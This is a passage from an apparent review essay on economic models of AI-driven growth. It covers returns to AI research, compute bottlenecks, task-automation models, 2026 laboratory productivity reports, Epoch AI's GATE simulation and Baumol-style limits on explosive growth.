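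The evidence is compatible with both a feedback loop that fades and one that leads to explosive growth. Companies know how much computation they used to train their recent models, and publishing those figures would probably narrow the range of plausible outcomes more than another theoretical paper would.

Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research. In the past, companies hired more researchers and bought more chips for their experiments. If progress needed both, an r based on their combined growth describes what happens when both keep growing, but a software intelligence explosion would increase only the number of researchers.

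### More researchers on the same chips

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, and many tests use a lot of chips. If the number of tests limits progress, a company with a million AI researchers may do little better than one with a thousand and the same number of chips.

The severity of this bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation. The formula from the laundry example, with chips in place of the lone worker, implies that 100 times as many researchers using the same chips would do about 35 times as much research if the elasticity were 2.58, but less than twice as much if it were 0.5. If it were near zero, the additional researchers would achieve almost nothing.

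Whitfill and Wu worked out the condition for an explosion in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1, as usual. If it equals 1, r times researchers' share of the work must exceed 1, because that share dilutes their contribution. When computation accounts for half of research, for instance, r must be above 2. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires software to be so easy to improve that a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without any AI. They considered that fairly implausible, and human researchers clearly haven't set one off.

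They then tried to estimate the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies use more than 1% more computation per employee when its relative price falls by 1%, the two are good substitutes. The estimated increase was 2.58%, which would allow an explosion if r is above 1.

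Their alternative version counted experiments instead of raw computation. As the largest models grow, a researcher may need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them. If the price of computation halves but the newest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Measured this way, the cost of experiments rose faster than salaries, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

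The two results point to opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to choose between them. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The employee counts don't separate researchers from sales and operations staff, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources.

The figures for research computation are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently. The method still works with the wrong ratio if the true ratio is constant, but assuming a constant ratio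 for a decade implies that the number of full-scale experiments each company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledged that this is a bad assumption for a study of whether experiments are scarce.

Eth and Davidson had anticipated the objection. They named a shortage of computation for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model as obstacles to an explosion. But they argued that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI researchers could keep speeding them up on the same chips.

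Better algorithms let a company run more useful experiments on the same hardware if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model that counts experiments, better algorithms improve the company's research runs and its largest training run by the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments it can run doesn't change.

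A better reply is that AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. If a company can predict how a large model will behave from tests a thousandth of its size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu assumed that this ability stays constant, but better researchers might improve it by choosing their tests more carefully and discarding bad ideas before testing them. There must be some limit, since a large model may behave in ways that no small version does, but nobody has measured it.

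Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and computation and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labor in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both.

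### More copies or better researchers

Another weakness of the simple model of the loop is that it measures research as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, finds this implausible.

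He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per chip on the tasks it can handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can handle. People do the remaining tasks. His preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61.

Gains in AI efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion because the tasks that only humans can do become the limit. At that elasticity, if AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise total research only about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. Gains in capability alone can't sustain one either, because the chips can only run so many AI researchers. If a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more, letting AI do a larger share of the tasks can never give it more than 1,100 researchers' worth of work. Past a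 certain point, it only spreads the same chips over more tasks.

Each kind of progress thus has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimated r at 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). At these central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research roughly doubles the supply of AI labor and raises the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold. When he drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations.

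The efficiency figure was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and it depends mainly on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest algorithmic progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs.

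The capability estimate comes from METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combined this trend with data on how long the tasks in METR's tests take people, assuming that each doubling of length leaves the same fraction of tasks out of reach. But METR counts a task as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time, and a researcher who fails half the time still needs somebody to check the work. Long tasks may also differ from short ones in ways other than length. An estimate of 3.45 leaves some room for such errors before it falls below 1.

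AI never does all of the research in Tadepalli's model. Earlier studies, including Eth and Davidson's and one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden on how large an explosion would be, began with AI that had already replaced every researcher. In Tadepalli's, an explosion depends on whether the human share of research is shrinking fast enough, which researchers can measure now. He leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training, so his 49% is the chance of an explosion if neither kind of computation becomes scarce. Anyone who takes the compute objection seriously would put the chance lower.

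The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence, also uses a single measure of research in its model. Tadepalli lists the model with those that use Jones's equation and measure research in uniform units of efficiency. So the group takes from this line of work the idea that a growing supply of AI researchers has to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. It also inherits the assumption about Radford and the students, so a large supply of mediocre AI researchers may contribute more in such a model than in a laboratory.

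### Links back to the economy

If software alone falls short of the threshold, other feedback loops might make up the difference. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the software loop with the economy-wide loop from the 2021 report. Korinek, a co-author, had reviewed the 2021 draft.

They treat the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one can help research in another. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

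A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress assumes that all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors are automated. Within six years, output growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give an infinite value. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough. Because the simulation starts with software research fully automated, it doesn't predict when the six years would begin. But it shows that a small amount of automation in other sectors can have a large effect once software research is automated.

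Cunningham and colleagues build on the same approach and show how the feedback loops add up. A loop's strength is the product of the effects along it. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of new discoveries by 1%, the loop has a strength of 0.5. Progress accelerates by itself if the loops' combined strength, after allowing for diminishing returns, exceeds 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 wouldn't be enough alone. If AI also earned money, and spending it on training chips and data added 0.2 and spending it on research chips added another 0.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

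The economic loops can run through one company's revenue as well as through the whole economy. A firm with better AI can sell more of it and use the revenue to buy more chips, even if GDP hardly changes. Revenue at AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending, so this loop's strength depends partly on what investors expect. Local opposition to data centers can also weaken the loop, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

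The software loop could also accelerate without much effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help people in the rest of the economy. An AI system can check very quickly whether a change makes a program run faster, but finding out whether a new management strategy works may take months. AI might therefore become very good at software optimization, mathematics and similar problems while improving slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

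Even in software, a burst of progress may run out. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computation by 90% would reduce the total by 45%. Eliminating it would reduce the total by half, and progress would then stop until somebody improved the other process. Some processes also have natural limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can't become more than twice as efficient. A few months of very fast progress therefore wouldn't prove that an explosion had started.

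### What laboratories reported in 2026

The best public evidence on whether the loop is speeding up comes from AI companies. In the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic reported that its researchers estimated AI made them about four times as productive. The company also said that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview's were better than human researchers' 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

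These figures show that companies rely on AI far more than they did, but the figures measure different things. Lines of code are an input to research, and more of them may not lead to more discoveries. A share can grow 100-fold only if it started at 1% or less. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, well below Anthropic's figure, and people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them. In early 2025, an experiment found that AI made engineers less productive.

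Test results are mixed as well. AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours at optimizing programs, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Another 2026 study, which examined AI systems' attempts to do research without help, found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

Cunningham and colleagues used the reported gains to check how close the loop is to the threshold. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

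1. The returns to research, r, which they set at 1.
2. The increase in the index when effective compute grows. In their data, a 1% increase adds about 0.065 points, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points.
3. The percentage by which one additional point raises research effort. This is the quantity they wanted to find.

The product exceeds 1 if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers at least 15% more productive.

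They estimated the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. When 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Reaching 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same period. They concluded that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

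That conclusion is sensitive to the value of r. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year instead of threefold while research inputs are still tripling, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% in the calculation. But research inputs may also have grown faster, especially now that AI does so much of the coding, which would bring r back down.

The 9% is probably also too high because it assumes that a fourfold gain for engineers means four times as much research, although research also needs experiments. By one estimate, researchers account for a third of the cost of training large models. At that share, and with no increase in experiments, four times as much labor raises research effort by only about 60%. Each point on the index then adds about 3%, far below either threshold. The compute-bottleneck dispute thus affects the reading of current data as well as the forecasts,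 and the case that acceleration has already begun looks weak for both reasons.

Cunningham and colleagues don't find that reassuring about the next few years, because the third quantity isn't constant. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the next few points on the index may help them even more.

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study that asked how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Even if Clark is right, the second successor could take longer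 to build than the first if r is below 1.

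## Later models of the whole economy

A burst of progress inside AI companies could leave the rest of the economy almost unchanged for years. In 2021 Davidson asked about the whole economy, and Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at Epoch AI, returned to his question. They reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), then helped build GATE, a simulation of the world economy that Epoch released in March 2025.

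Erdil and Besiroglu kept Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth but measured growth against the highest world output of any earlier year. If a war halved output and the recovery then added 40%, output would still be 30% below its peak, so the recovery wouldn't count. They also assumed that AI able to do most or all jobs would arrive, and examined what would follow.

### How AI workers could speed up growth

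They begin with a version of Davidson's argument. Suppose output doubles and society keeps investing the same share of it, so spending on machines, AI workers and research doubles too. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy, doubling research input eventually makes technology about 25% better. If doubling the machines and AI workers also doubles output, the better technology raises output to 2.5 times its original level, and the next round of investment is larger still.

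The argument leaves some room for error, because growth would accelerate as long as doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by more than about 60%.

Their next argument does without new ideas. Technology stays fixed, and people simply invest in more AI workers and more machines. Using American data, they derived a formula for how fast such an economy would grow in the long run:

growth rate ≈ 1,262 × s / c^0.7

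Here s is the share of output that people save and c is the cost in dollars of building an AI system that does one person's work. They took Carlsmith's best guess for the computing power of a brain, 10^15 operations a second, and estimated that chips to match it would cost about $15,000. Growth is then about 1.5 times the saving rate, so 30% growth requires a saving rate of 20%. Western countries have historically saved about that much, and East Asian countries such as Japan and China have saved considerably more.

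The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. The table applies the formula to several complications that Erdil and Besiroglu mention and to one problem with their arithmetic.

| Assumption | Cost of an AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Their main estimate | $15,000 | 20% |
| The same, but chips and machines lose 30% of their value each year | $15,000 | 40% |
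| Chip capacity counted per year | $36,000 | 37% |
| Every AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 83% |
| Matching a brain takes 10^16 operations a second | $150,000 | 100% |
| Chips are ten times cheaper | $1,500 | 4% |

The third row corrects what looks like a slip. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a $30,000 chip that runs 40% of the time for three years and uses $30,000 of electricity. Their figure for yearly computation per dollar is close to what that chip delivers per dollar over all three years.

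The last row shows why the other rows didn't worry them much. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so chips would be ten times cheaper in a little over eight years at that rate. Robots might also get cheaper as factories made more of them, though nobody knows by how much. The formula makes explosive growth plausible if capable AI arrives a decade or two after 2023, but the case for it was shaky at 2023 prices.

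Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that AI could cause a surge of explosive growth even if growth later returned to normal. If AI took over 90% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold, which averages more than 30% a year if it happens within about 17 years. The hundredfold figure assumes practically unlimited AI labor, but they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They considered this argument less robust than the other two.

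### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, where "unlikely" means 10–33% and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The economic and military rewards would make lasting worldwide limits hard to enforce |
| Land, energy or machinery runs short | 10–33% | There is room to expand a long way first |
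| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | A delay of more than 30–40 years is implausible, and the last tasks add the most output |
| AI is too unreliable to trust | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of all tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Statistical agencies would have to make large errors in a predictable direction |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Adding AI workers could be enough without new ideas |
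| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% | This probably applies to only 5–10% of tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them allowed output to buy more labor |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

If the objections were independent, the probability that none succeeds would be about 57% using the bottom of each range and 9% using the top. If each of the first five had a 20% chance of succeeding and each of the others had a 5% chance, it would be 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate was higher, at "about as likely as not", which means 33–66% on their scale.

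They defended the higher figure by arguing that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For instance, if large numbers of AI systems are very good at solving problems, they might find ways around shortages of both land and machinery. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on how strongly the objections are linked, which nobody has measured.

Their reply about slow automation is stronger than it first appears, because a steady pace of automation can produce explosive growth near the end, provided that the last tasks can be automated. Suppose AI takes over 1% of all tasks each year for a century. With an elasticity of two thirds and unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, output grows by about 3% in the first year, 6% in the year after the halfway point, and 33% in the year when AI's share of tasks goes from 89% to 90%.

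They compared AI regulation with nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also described how Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself from the 1780s to the 1840s by restricting the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway. This is good evidence that a valuable technology is hard to contain, but weaker evidence about whether a country would let AI replace its own judges and doctors, because enforcement is easier there and the people affected have political influence.

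Erdil and Besiroglu's reply about statistics addresses only part of Korinek's objection to GWP. They point out that later revisions of American GDP figures show little consistent bias. They also cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. But Korinek was concerned that even accurate statistics might miss an AI boom. Elsewhere, Erdil and Besiroglu say they care most about AI's power to change the physical world, which might show up in energy use, military strength or chip production even if GWP growth stayed low.

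### How far they disagree with Davidson

Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds of explosive growth this century if AI can do nearly all human work, and said a probability below 20% in that case would be unreasonably low. They also warned against high confidence, because the forecast extends growth models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

The review's introduction has a bolder estimate, about an even chance that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. The rest of the review doesn't support that. If widespread automation had a two-thirds chance of happening, for example, and explosive growth then had an even chance of following, the chance of both would be only one in three.

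Erdil and Besiroglu also describe Davidson's 30% as his probability given sufficiently advanced AI, although it was his overall estimate for the century. His estimate for explosive growth if AI could replace workers in time was more than one third, which is compatible with their 50%. They therefore seem less optimistic relative to Davidson than comparing 50% with 30% suggests.

A more substantial difference is that they rely less on economic history. They think semi-endogenous growth theory explains the past fairly well, but their argument about the number of AI workers would hold even if it didn't. Garfinkel's doubts about ancient population figures would weaken that argument only a little, and much less than a high price for robots would.

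### How GATE works

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) turns this kind of argument into a full simulation, with modules for computation, automation and production. *GATE*, the paper that presents it, lists Erdil and Besiroglu among six core contributors.

The computation module converts spending into effective compute. People can increase it by buying chips or by paying for research on better chips or software. Both kinds of research follow Jones's equation, with dollars in place of researchers, and progress slows as each technology nears a ceiling. Better software immediately makes every existing chip more effective, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterward. About 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

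In GATE, new chips also cost more when the chip stock is growing faster. The size of the increase depends on an exponent, which the team sets above 2. The table shows an example with an exponent of 3 and an adjustment time of one year.

| New chips per year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost compared with the ordinary price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 300% | 7 times |

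The automation module divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. GATE uses Davidson's FLOP gap from 2023 but connects the two ends of the gap with a simple formula:

share of tasks automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

C is the effective compute in the largest training run, adjusted for longer thinking. The share of tasks AI can do starts at f₀, begins to rise when C reaches C₀, and reaches 100% at C₁. If f₀ is 5%, C₀ is 10^32 FLOP and C₁ is 10^36 FLOP, AI can do about 53% of tasks at 10^34 FLOP.

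A drawback of the formula is that changing an assumption about the hardest tasks also changes the forecast for easier ones. For example, raising C₁ to 10^39 FLOP and leaving C₀ alone cuts the share at 10^34 FLOP from 53% to 32%. Davidson's 2023 code had a similar link between harder and easier tasks, though it worked in the opposite direction.

GATE then calculates how many AI workers the remaining compute can support on each task, dividing the compute assigned to the task by the amount needed to match one person. Hard tasks take more compute per worker. AI can also handle some tasks slightly beyond its training by thinking for longer, but this takes much more compute. In one version of the trade-off, a task that needs ten times as much training as the model has received takes 100 times as much compute to run. A bigger training run removes this penalty, so part of its benefit is that AI workers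 need less compute.

In the production module, human and AI labor add together on each task that AI can do, and people do the rest. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks immediately. Users can instead assume that nobody ever changes task, although the team found that this usually has only a modest effect on growth. The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the remaining human tasks limit output. The result then combines with machinery and, if the user chooses, with a fixed input such as land.

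In GATE, an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary machinery, chips, chip research and software research. The planner aims to maximize a typical household's well-being over all future years, with less weight on later ones. Davidson's 2023 simulation could move forward one period at a time because its spending followed preset rules. GATE has to solve for all periods at once because the best choice today depends on what AI will be able to do later. The program starts with a guess at the economy's whole path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise total well-being.

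### The growth path

Epoch's announcement of *GATE* reported that world output would grow 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year while AI was automating the economy. That is roughly 6% to 60% a year, so growth doesn't always reach Davidson's 30% threshold. Growth speeds up as automation proceeds, with the largest gains near the end, and much of the change happens over about a decade. Even with modest returns to research, the world in the model gets enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. The model assumes, however, that enough compute would eventually automate any task.

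The paper describes how the main settings change the path:

- A smaller gap between C₀ and C₁ makes automation abrupt, and a larger one spreads it out.
- Higher costs for rapid expansion delay the growth of the chip stock.
- Lower ceilings on chips or software can make progress in one of them stall.
- A lower elasticity of substitution reduces the gain from automating only some tasks.

Epoch AI left a detailed analysis of the model's predictions for a later paper. It warns in the documentation that the results are conditional forecasts, not what it expects to happen, and it considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. The search for the best path can also go wrong, so users who get a strange result can change the settings slightly to see whether it persists.

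### Investing before AI pays off

The planner's foresight has its clearest effect at the start of the simulation. With GATE's default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch's team put actual spending on compute at about 0.2% of world output, so the planner raises spending roughly a hundredfold before AI has automated much more work.

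A simplified calculation shows why a planner might do that. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a household's well-being, and ignore the lower weight on later years. A household that gave up a fifth of its consumption for ten years would lose as much well-being as it would gain from about three years of doubled consumption. If automation eventually raised consumption a hundredfold, the household would recover the loss in about six months. A planner who was sure of that increase would therefore want to start investing at once.

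GATE removes the 2023 framework's arbitrary trigger for higher spending but goes to the opposite extreme by assuming a planner who knows exactly how much compute full automation will take. Epoch's team called the 20% figure unrealistic and linked it to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when in practice it would probably need robots and other equipment.

Two optional settings make the planner less eager to invest. One gives it several theories about how far automation can go, such as 40%, 70% or 100% of tasks. The theories agree about the early stages, so the planner can rule one out only when automation passes the point where that theory predicts it will stop. This usually delays investment. Automation always continues to 100% in the simulation, so the setting can show the effects of excessive caution by investors, but not what happens if their caution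 is justified.

The other setting accounts for companies not receiving all the benefits of their research, since competitors can copy it. The planner behaves as if research were less productive and invests less in it. Epoch AI acknowledges that its implementation also reduces the real benefits of research, which makes the results too conservative.

Actual investment in AI in 2025 was a tiny fraction of what GATE's planner would have chosen. This is evidence against combining the model's technology assumptions with the assumption that markets invest as a well-informed planner would. The technology assumptions could still be right, because real investors face uncertainty and competition that the model's default settings leave out.

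### The missing feedback

GATE leaves out a large part of the loop that Davidson described in 2021. In the model, AI can improve chips and software, but technology in the rest of the economy stays fixed. AI can do a chemist's work, for example, but it never discovers a chemical process that makes other industries more productive.

Epoch's team admitted that leaving out general research could make their growth estimates much too low. They did so partly because including it would often make output infinite at a finite date, and a planner can't sensibly maximize well-being over a future with infinite consumption. Their best method for modeling investment, which relied on such a planner, was therefore hard to combine with the accelerating growth that had made the 2021 report interesting.

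The omission also changes the long-run result. Once AI does every task, and research can't improve chips or software any further, growth can only come from adding more machines and AI workers. Doubling them doubles output, as in the m = 1 case of Davidson's simple example, so growth stays fast but no longer accelerates. If land or another fixed resource matters, doubling everything else less than doubles output, and growth slows.

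GATE also leaves out possible shortages of training data, competition between AI companies and new kinds of work for people. It has no prices, wages or interest rates, which makes it harder to compare with what markets expect.

Epoch AI published a review by Ben Golub, who thought the project valuable because it gave economists "a starting point to argue about" but called some of the assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of AI models controversial. He wanted a clearer account of how the cost of running a model rises with its size. This relationship affects the results because running costs determine how many AI workers the economy can afford, as they did in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula.

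The 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues fills the largest gap by letting AI speed up research throughout the economy, but it drops the planner's careful choice of investment. The table compares GATE with Davidson's two earlier works.

| | 2021 report | 2023 framework | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can accumulate | Capital and technology, plus labor once AI can replace workers | Capital, chips and AI technology | Capital, chips and AI technology |
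| Technology in the rest of the economy | Improves through research, which AI can speed up | Improves at a fixed rate | Doesn't improve |
| How tasks combine | Depends on the growth model | Elasticity of about two thirds | Elasticity below 1, set by the user |
| How people invest | A fixed share of output in the simplest example | Preset growth rates that rise when AI can do 6% of tasks | A planner chooses the best path in advance |
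| Main result | About a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year by 2100 | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Growth of roughly 6–60% a year during automation |

### Who cites whom

Erdil and Besiroglu cite the 2021 report for its definition of explosive growth and for the argument that growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. They also thank Davidson for his feedback and Open Philanthropy for its support. They cite Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* as an earlier version of their argument about the effects of a growing digital workforce. They also cite Benjamin Jones's and Garfinkel's reviews of the report for the objection that regulation could hold growth back.

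But they credit a 2020 survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek with the central result, that growth tends to explode in models where machines can replace labor. They also describe a model that Hanson published in 2001, in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% a year to about 40%. Davidson's 2021 report was therefore one of several sources for the idea.

GATE's connection to the 2021 report is less direct. The GATE paper cites Davidson's 2023 framework for the automation formula and the FLOP gap, and Erdil and Besiroglu's review for possible bottlenecks, but it doesn't cite the 2021 report. GATE and the report both treat AI as a way to turn labor into something that output can buy more of. Erdil and Besiroglu certainly knew Davidson's version of this idea, but the GATE paper also cites Trammell and Korinek, so the resemblance doesn't show where GATE's team got it. The same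 is true of the research equations, for which the team cites Jones's 1995 paper directly.

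## How hard-to-automate tasks and physical limits could hold growth down

GATE reaches its highest growth rates partly because it assumes that AI can eventually do every task. Many economists who doubt explosive growth accept the feedback loop in Davidson's 2021 report but question that assumption. They expect some necessary work to stay slow or expensive and to limit what the rest of the economy can gain from AI.

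### Why the slowest tasks matter most

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that when productivity grows quickly in one part of the economy, that part often shrinks as a share of the total, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, illustrates it with corn. In 2018 an Illinois farmer set a record by harvesting 3.5 million pounds in 12 hours with a single combine. But because machines like this made food so cheap, farming has fallen from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, and an even better combine would hardly affect GDP.

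Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built this effect into a model of automation. (The two Joneses are Benjamin and Charles, who developed the semi-endogenous growth model.) Output requires many different tasks, which are poor substitutes for one another. People do some of them and machines do the rest:

Y = A·[x^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1−x)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the share of tasks that machines do, and A, K and L are technology, capital and labor as before. A negative ρ means an elasticity below 1, as in the laundry example.

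At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to simple fractions. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks. Let a be the output of each automated task and h the output of each remaining task, both starting at 1. Then:

1/Y = 0.9/a + 0.1/h

If machines produce ten times as much on the automated 90% of tasks, total output rises about 5.3-fold. If they produce 100 times as much, it rises 9.2-fold. Even if the automated tasks became free and unlimited, total output would rise only tenfold, because the other 10% of tasks would produce no more than before.

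People who used to do the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, however. If they all do, each remaining task gets ten times as much labor, so h is 10 and output is 100 times its original level.

The table shows how the limit changes with the elasticity. "Workers stay" means that the remaining tasks get no extra labor.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half of tasks free, workers move | 90% of tasks free, workers stay | 90% of tasks free, workers move |
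|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |

Aghion and colleagues showed that when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, output could become infinite within a finite time even if machines never took over some of the tasks.

Every figure in the table is finite, so partial automation can't sustain explosive growth forever. But the limits can be large. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output by about 14. If the automated tasks are free and workers move to the remaining ones, AI would have to take over 84% of tasks to allow that much growth at an elasticity of 0.3, 73% at 0.5 and 58% at two thirds.

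The model can also explain why two centuries of automation haven't sped up growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can settle at a steady rate. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, people still earn about two thirds of all income even when machines do almost all tasks, because the few remaining tasks are necessary and expensive.

### Benjamin Jones's review of the 2021 report

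Benjamin Jones declined to give a probability but wrote that 30% annual growth struck him as very unlikely. He argued that 25 years of it would make people 1,000 times richer. The correct figure is about 700, and a 1,000-fold increase would take a little over 26 years.

The slip makes little difference to his argument. American income per person is about 100 times the level at which people starve, so he compared a 1,000-fold rise to repeating all the gains in human history ten times. A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out compounding. Income doubles 6.6 times when it grows 100-fold. It would double 9.5 times in 25 years of 30% growth, which would multiply it by 706. That is about 1.4 times as many doublings as in all of history, which would still be extraordinary. Davidson added that much of humanity's earlier technological progress had gone into feeding more people instead of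 making them richer.

Davidson had also pointed out that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise might be possible. Jones replied that the ratio depends heavily on the ancient growth rate chosen. Starting at 0.03% would make the rise hundredfold, and the same reasoning would then make 300% growth plausible. He thought the data showed only that growth could increase by about three percentage points.

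Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive and said he was less inclined to rely on it. But he imagined an economist in 1600 using Jones's argument to wrongly dismiss 3% growth, because growth had never risen by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The example is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but it doesn't make it likely.

#### New equipment and old interests

To double productivity every two or three years, firms would have to keep replacing their equipment. Jones pointed out that the change from horses to airplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and made stables and coach drivers almost useless. An equally large change within a few years would make airplanes and pilots obsolete, and airplane owners and pilots' unions would fight it. Most people already live in countries that haven't adopted today's technology.

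Davidson suggested ways around this. Some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world output per person. If AI let everyone live that well within 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. He thought this wouldn't need much new infrastructure, which seems doubtful, since a rich person's spending includes large houses and other people's time. Jones objected that poor countries are mostly poor because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would solve them. Davidson replied that skills also matter and that AI could supply them.

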